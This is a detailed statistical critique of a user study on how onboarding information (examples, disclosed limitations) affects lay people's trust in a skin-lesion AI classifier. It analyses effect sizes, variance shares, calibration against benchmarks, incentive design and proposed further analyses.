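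Each participant then judged one of five packages of 15 cases, also assigned at random. The classifier did better on some packages than on others. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They filled in the 30-item Trust in AI Scale before the first case and after the last. The researchers compared the answers with six benchmarks, including the accuracy stated in the instructions and the classifier's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the cases seen.

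Assigning packages separately from onboarding was a good decision because it gave every onboarding condition about the same mix of cases. It also created 25 combinations with about 17 people in each. The statistical models use these combinations as the units for comparing onboarding conditions, which leaves only 16 degrees of freedom. This is a sound precaution in case a kind of onboarding works with some packages and not others, but it makes the comparisons less precise than one might expect with 418 people.

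### What participants reported

Case-wise trust and trustworthiness both averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated accuracy averaged 0.72. The three ratings correlated at .87 to .93. Ventura and colleagues merged trust with trustworthiness and concluded that people may not reliably tell these ideas apart without guidance. People may also have given similar answers because they had to set three sliders 15 times. Katzke and colleagues had recommended asking few questions per case to avoid overburdening participants. Giving each participant only one of the three sliders would show whether the wording affects the ratings.

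The averages for each kind of onboarding, before any adjustment for differences between the groups, follow from the published coefficients:

| Onboarding | Questionnaire after the task | Case-wise trust |
|---|---|---|
| Little information (control) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Positive examples | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Negative examples | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Both kinds of example | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Limitations | 0.75 | 0.73 |

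People who read about the system's limitations trusted its predictions 6 points more than the control group did. Their accuracy estimates were also higher, at about 75 per cent compared with 69. Perhaps admitting to limitations made the developer seem more honest, or perhaps readers inferred that the system was safe in situations the warning didn't mention. Positive and negative examples had similar effects.

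There is moderate evidence that disclosing limitations has an effect. The p-values are about 0.015 for trust and 0.008 for estimated accuracy, but the researchers made seven comparisons between conditions for each measure. A simple correction for seven tests would require a p-value below 0.007.

#### Did disclosing limitations improve calibration?

According to the abstract, disclosing limitations "reliably impacts trust calibration" on the case-wise measures. The other results suggest that calibration became worse when measured against accuracy, although the abstract's wording is easy to read as describing an improvement.

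The questionnaire scores differed significantly from the average accuracy of the cases in every condition except the control group, which had the lowest score. After adjustment for the control variables, that score was about 0.70 and the next lowest was about 0.73. The average accuracy must therefore have been closer to 0.70 than to 0.73, or below about 0.72. This means the control group's accuracy estimates, at about 0.70 after the same adjustment, were closer to the average accuracy than the 0.75 estimated by people who had read about limitations. Using the text about limitations as a warning would probably have increased overtrust.

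#### Is the questionnaire less sensitive?

Ventura and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire is less sensitive to onboarding than the case-wise ratings. In the unadjusted data, reading about limitations raised the questionnaire score by 0.068 (p = 0.02) and case-wise trust by 0.063. After the researchers adjusted for participants' general propensity to trust and other differences, the effect on the questionnaire fell to 0.044 and was no longer significant (p = 0.115), while the effect on case-wise trust fell only to 0.057.

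The adjusted effects are roughly 0.26 standard deviations for the questionnaire and 0.44 for case-wise trust. Each has a margin of error of more than 0.3 either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that they differ. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the two effects differ significantly. To test for a difference, the researchers would have to put both measures in one model and check whether the effect of onboarding depends on the measure.

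Adjusting for propensity to trust was reasonable because the researchers measured it before participants saw the AI. Completion time is a riskier control because it differed between conditions (p = 0.011), and adjusting for something that onboarding changed can hide part of onboarding's effect. In this study, completion time was barely related to trust, so adjusting for it probably did little harm.

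The questionnaire was clearly less sensitive to the *cases*. The package a participant saw explained 0.2 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, compared with 6.4 per cent for case-wise trust and 6.8 per cent for estimated accuracy. This may be largely because ability is only one of the scale's six dimensions, and watching a classifier misjudge a mole gives people little reason to change their answers about its integrity. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* confirmed the six dimensions with a further 1,204 people and presents this breadth as an advantage over older scales. The breadth is an advantage for studying attitudes to AI, but it dilutes the relevant items when the aim is to measure a response to 15 predictions.

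### How much of the package effect is arithmetic?

The package explained 6.4 per cent of the variance in case-wise trust and 6.8 per cent of the variance in estimated accuracy. When the researchers replaced the ratings with their distance from a benchmark, these shares rose to 30.6 and 33.1 per cent, averaged over the six benchmarks. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in prediction quality between the packages.

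The subtraction artefact offers a simpler explanation, and the published figures are detailed enough to show how large it is. The package's share of the variance is

share = B/(B + W)

where B is the variance between packages and W is the variance among people who saw the same package. For case-wise trust, the standard deviations are 0.032 and 0.122, so B is 0.0010, W is 0.0149 and the share is 6.4 per cent.

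Subtracting each package's benchmark from its ratings leaves W at 0.0149, because everyone who saw a given package has the same number subtracted. For the share to reach 30.6 per cent, B has to rise to about 0.0066, more than six times its original value. No participant changed a rating, so all of the rise comes from differences between the benchmarks.

Even if people had ignored the packages completely, the package would still explain about 26 per cent of the variance after the benchmark was subtracted from the ratings. To estimate this, we assume that the small differences in average ratings between packages were unrelated to the benchmark, and we treat the average of 30.6 per cent as the result for one typical benchmark. The variance of the benchmark is then about 0.0055. The 26 per cent is the share we would expect if we shuffled the ratings at random between packages and subtracted the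 benchmark again.

The rise even counts against the idea that participants followed quality closely. If m is the average rating for a package, a is its benchmark, and β is how much m rises for each point that a rises, then

Var(m − a) = Var(m) + (1 − 2β)Var(a)

The variance between packages increases after subtraction only if β is below ½, meaning that ratings rise by less than half a point for each one-point increase in the benchmark. If ratings adjusted fully to the benchmark, β would be 1.

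These formulas apply to signed gaps, but the researchers may have used absolute gaps for at least some benchmarks. They found a significant difference between the control and limitations groups in three of the six analyses of case-wise trust, whereas signed gaps would give the same difference for every benchmark if both groups had the same mix of packages. Signed and absolute gaps have the same variances when nearly all the ratings fall on one side of the benchmark. When ratings fall on both sides, the exact variances differ, but the package can still explain variance in absolute gaps even if nobody responded to it.

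The share of variance explained also depends on the choice of benchmark. In the models with all the control variables, subtracting accuracy from the raw ratings raised the share explained in case-wise trust from 16.1 to 24.1 per cent, a much smaller increase. The shares were above average for precision, recall and F1, which vary more between small sets of cases.

#### What remains of the package effect

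Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the application influenced people more than anything they read beforehand. The raw ratings support a weaker claim. The package explained 6.4 per cent of the variance in case-wise trust, and adding the onboarding conditions explained another 5.4 per cent. For the questionnaire, onboarding explained more than the package, at 2.4 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent.

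Even the 6.4 per cent is an uncertain guide to other sets of lesions, because it comes from only five packages. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, note that variance estimates can be imprecise when a grouping variable has few levels. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* gives five groups as the minimum for a robust estimate, which the skin-lesion study only just meets. If package averages are normally distributed, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent.

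A difference in ratings between packages also does not show that people noticed errors, because one package may have contained more alarming lesions or higher reliability scores. Plotting the five average ratings against the five accuracies would be a useful first check, though five points could reveal only a very strong relationship.

### What the match with accuracy means

Average case-wise trust did not differ significantly from the average accuracy of the cases in any of the five conditions. The same was true of average estimated accuracy in four of the five. These results alone do not show that lay people, given three displays and no diagnoses, worked out how good the classifier was.

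A comparison within the study shows why that doesn't follow. Case-wise trust was 0.67 in the control group and 0.73 in the limitations group, a significant difference, yet both groups "matched" the same accuracy. Since the two values are 6 points apart, at least one must have been off by 3 points or more.

The test allowed errors larger than that. The standard error of each group's average was a little over 2 points. The researchers also adjusted the p-values for multiple testing. Since 25 of the 30 comparisons for case-wise trust were significant, finding another difference would have required a p-value below 0.01 among the remaining five. A gap of about 5 points could therefore count as a match. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would have checked whether the data rule out such a gap.

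The comparison also combines all five packages, so overtrust on one could cancel undertrust on another, and it reveals nothing about single predictions.

People rated different cases very differently. In the model of single ratings, the residual standard deviation was 24 points, compared with 9 points for differences between people's averages. Some of those 24 points may be noise, and some may be a response to alarming lesions or low reliability scores. Anyone who wants to use such a system mainly needs to know whether the predictions participants doubted were the wrong ones, but the published analyses don't show this because they average over the differences between cases.

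The questionnaire's match with recall is even harder to interpret. The average questionnaire score after the task was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Converting that scale to run from 0 to 1 gives an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.125, but the published models imply 0.73 and 0.17. The figures would fit if the researchers had instead set the lowest and highest scores in their sample, about 1.7 and 4.7, to 0 and 1. In that case, a participant's rescaled score would depend on who else took part, and comparing it with recall would make no sense.

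Ventura and colleagues warn that the matches may be due to chance, because the models for the matching benchmarks explained no more variance than the others. They don't claim that participants recognised the true accuracy. The warning is right, but the reason given for it is weak, because subtracting a benchmark that ratings follow closely can reduce the variance between packages. A low share of explained variance is therefore no evidence against a real match.

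### What the bonus rewarded

The 10 per cent of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy across their 15 predictions could earn £1.50. Averaged over all participants, that is 15p each, or 2 per cent of the basic payment. Only the accuracy estimates counted, so nobody had a financial reason to think about the trust sliders, although most people seem to have answered all three alike.

If the researchers scored the average of a participant's 15 estimates, she could win by setting every slider to the correct average, and she would gain nothing by working out which predictions were doubtful. If they scored each estimate by its distance from the outcome, she would do best to choose 0 or 100 every time. Under either rule, a prize for the top tenth encourages participants to take risks to beat the others.

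A participant's chance of winning a prize also depended on which package she saw. If nearly everyone's estimates average about 72 per cent, most prizes under the first method go to people whose package has an accuracy close to 72 per cent.

Another difficulty is that the "accuracy" of a single prediction has no obvious meaning when the output is a score out of 10. If the system gives a melanoma a 6, one participant might consider this correct, since 6 is on the malignant side of the scale, and another might call it 60 per cent accurate.

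### Could participants have learned?

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to find out when the classifier was wrong.

Learning without feedback is sometimes possible. Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model's arguments might differ when it is wrong, which could help users detect its errors. In the skin-lesion task, the clues would have had to come from the displays. A low reliability score could signal an unusual image, and a saliency map could show that the classifier was relying on something outside the mole. Katzke and colleagues show this happening when a user changes an image's brightness, but participants in the fixed version couldn't make such changes.

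People without feedback may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an experiment that separately varied how often advisers agreed with participants and how often the advisers were right. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on agreement but not on accuracy, although changes in their confidence in their own answers reflected both. Someone who has just learned a checklist for suspicious moles may likewise trust the classifier when it confirms her impression. Researchers could test this by asking participants for a diagnosis before showing them the classifier's.

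Trust fell slightly during the task, by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points from the first case to the last (p = 0.007). When the researchers added the onboarding conditions to the model, the decline was no longer significant (p = 0.134), and they concluded that experience no longer explained the changes in trust. But the estimated decline was still 0.2 points per case. The new model allowed a different slope for each condition, so this estimate and its p-value were for only one group, about a fifth of the sample, which made the estimate less precise. None of the other groups' slopes differed significantly from this group's, so the simplest reading is that trust fell slightly in every group.

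The researchers also tried to model calibration over time, but the models didn't fit reliably, so they sensibly did not report the results. The study therefore found no evidence of learning, but this doesn't show that people didn't learn. Participants may also have learned about the displays before their first rating, because they could practise by switching between example predictions. The median participant did so 13 times.

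Ventura and colleagues limit their conclusion to short experiments and acknowledge that the scenario was artificial. They note that a payment can't fully replace the motivation of someone worried about her own mole, and that many participants may never have considered having an AI system check their skin. They conclude that information given in advance doesn't ensure suitable trust and that short experience doesn't always help. Both conclusions are reasonable for this kind of task.

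### What the public data could still show

The most valuable addition would be a measure of discrimination, which is whether people rated correct predictions higher than wrong ones. The researchers say their supplement contains details of the calibration models and the comparisons with benchmarks, but neither shows this. They also suggest further uses for the data, such as studying the questionnaire's subscales and the relation between perceived understanding and effort, but they don't mention discrimination. Measuring it would require only the ratings for each case and whether each prediction was correct.

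Anyone with the data could calculate an AUC for each participant and average the results. For a participant who is guessing and sees ten correct predictions and five wrong ones, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.16. Averaging over 418 participants would reduce this to less than 0.01 if their errors were unrelated. But if the packages don't overlap, there are only 75 predictions, perhaps 25 of them wrong, and the same mistakes may have convinced everyone who saw them. In the worst case, the standard error of the average would be about 0.07. An average AUC of 0.55 could then reflect a few easily spotted mistakes, so the analysis should include random effects for cases as well as participants.

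The result would be easier to interpret alongside the AUC of the reliability score itself. If that score is no higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, participants who relied on it could not have discriminated well, and the developers should improve the score before the onboarding. If the score separates the two well but participants' ratings don't, people either overlooked it or didn't understand it. A regression of trust ratings on the displayed score would help distinguish these explanations, and would also show whether people simply copied the number.

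Separate results for "harmless" and "cancer" predictions would also be useful. Someone may trust the classifier too much when it calls a mole harmless and too little when it warns of cancer, and these errors have very different consequences. Estimating the gap between trust and performance for each kind of prediction, in each onboarding condition, would show whether reading about limitations made people more trusting of "harmless" predictions, which could lead them to ignore a melanoma.
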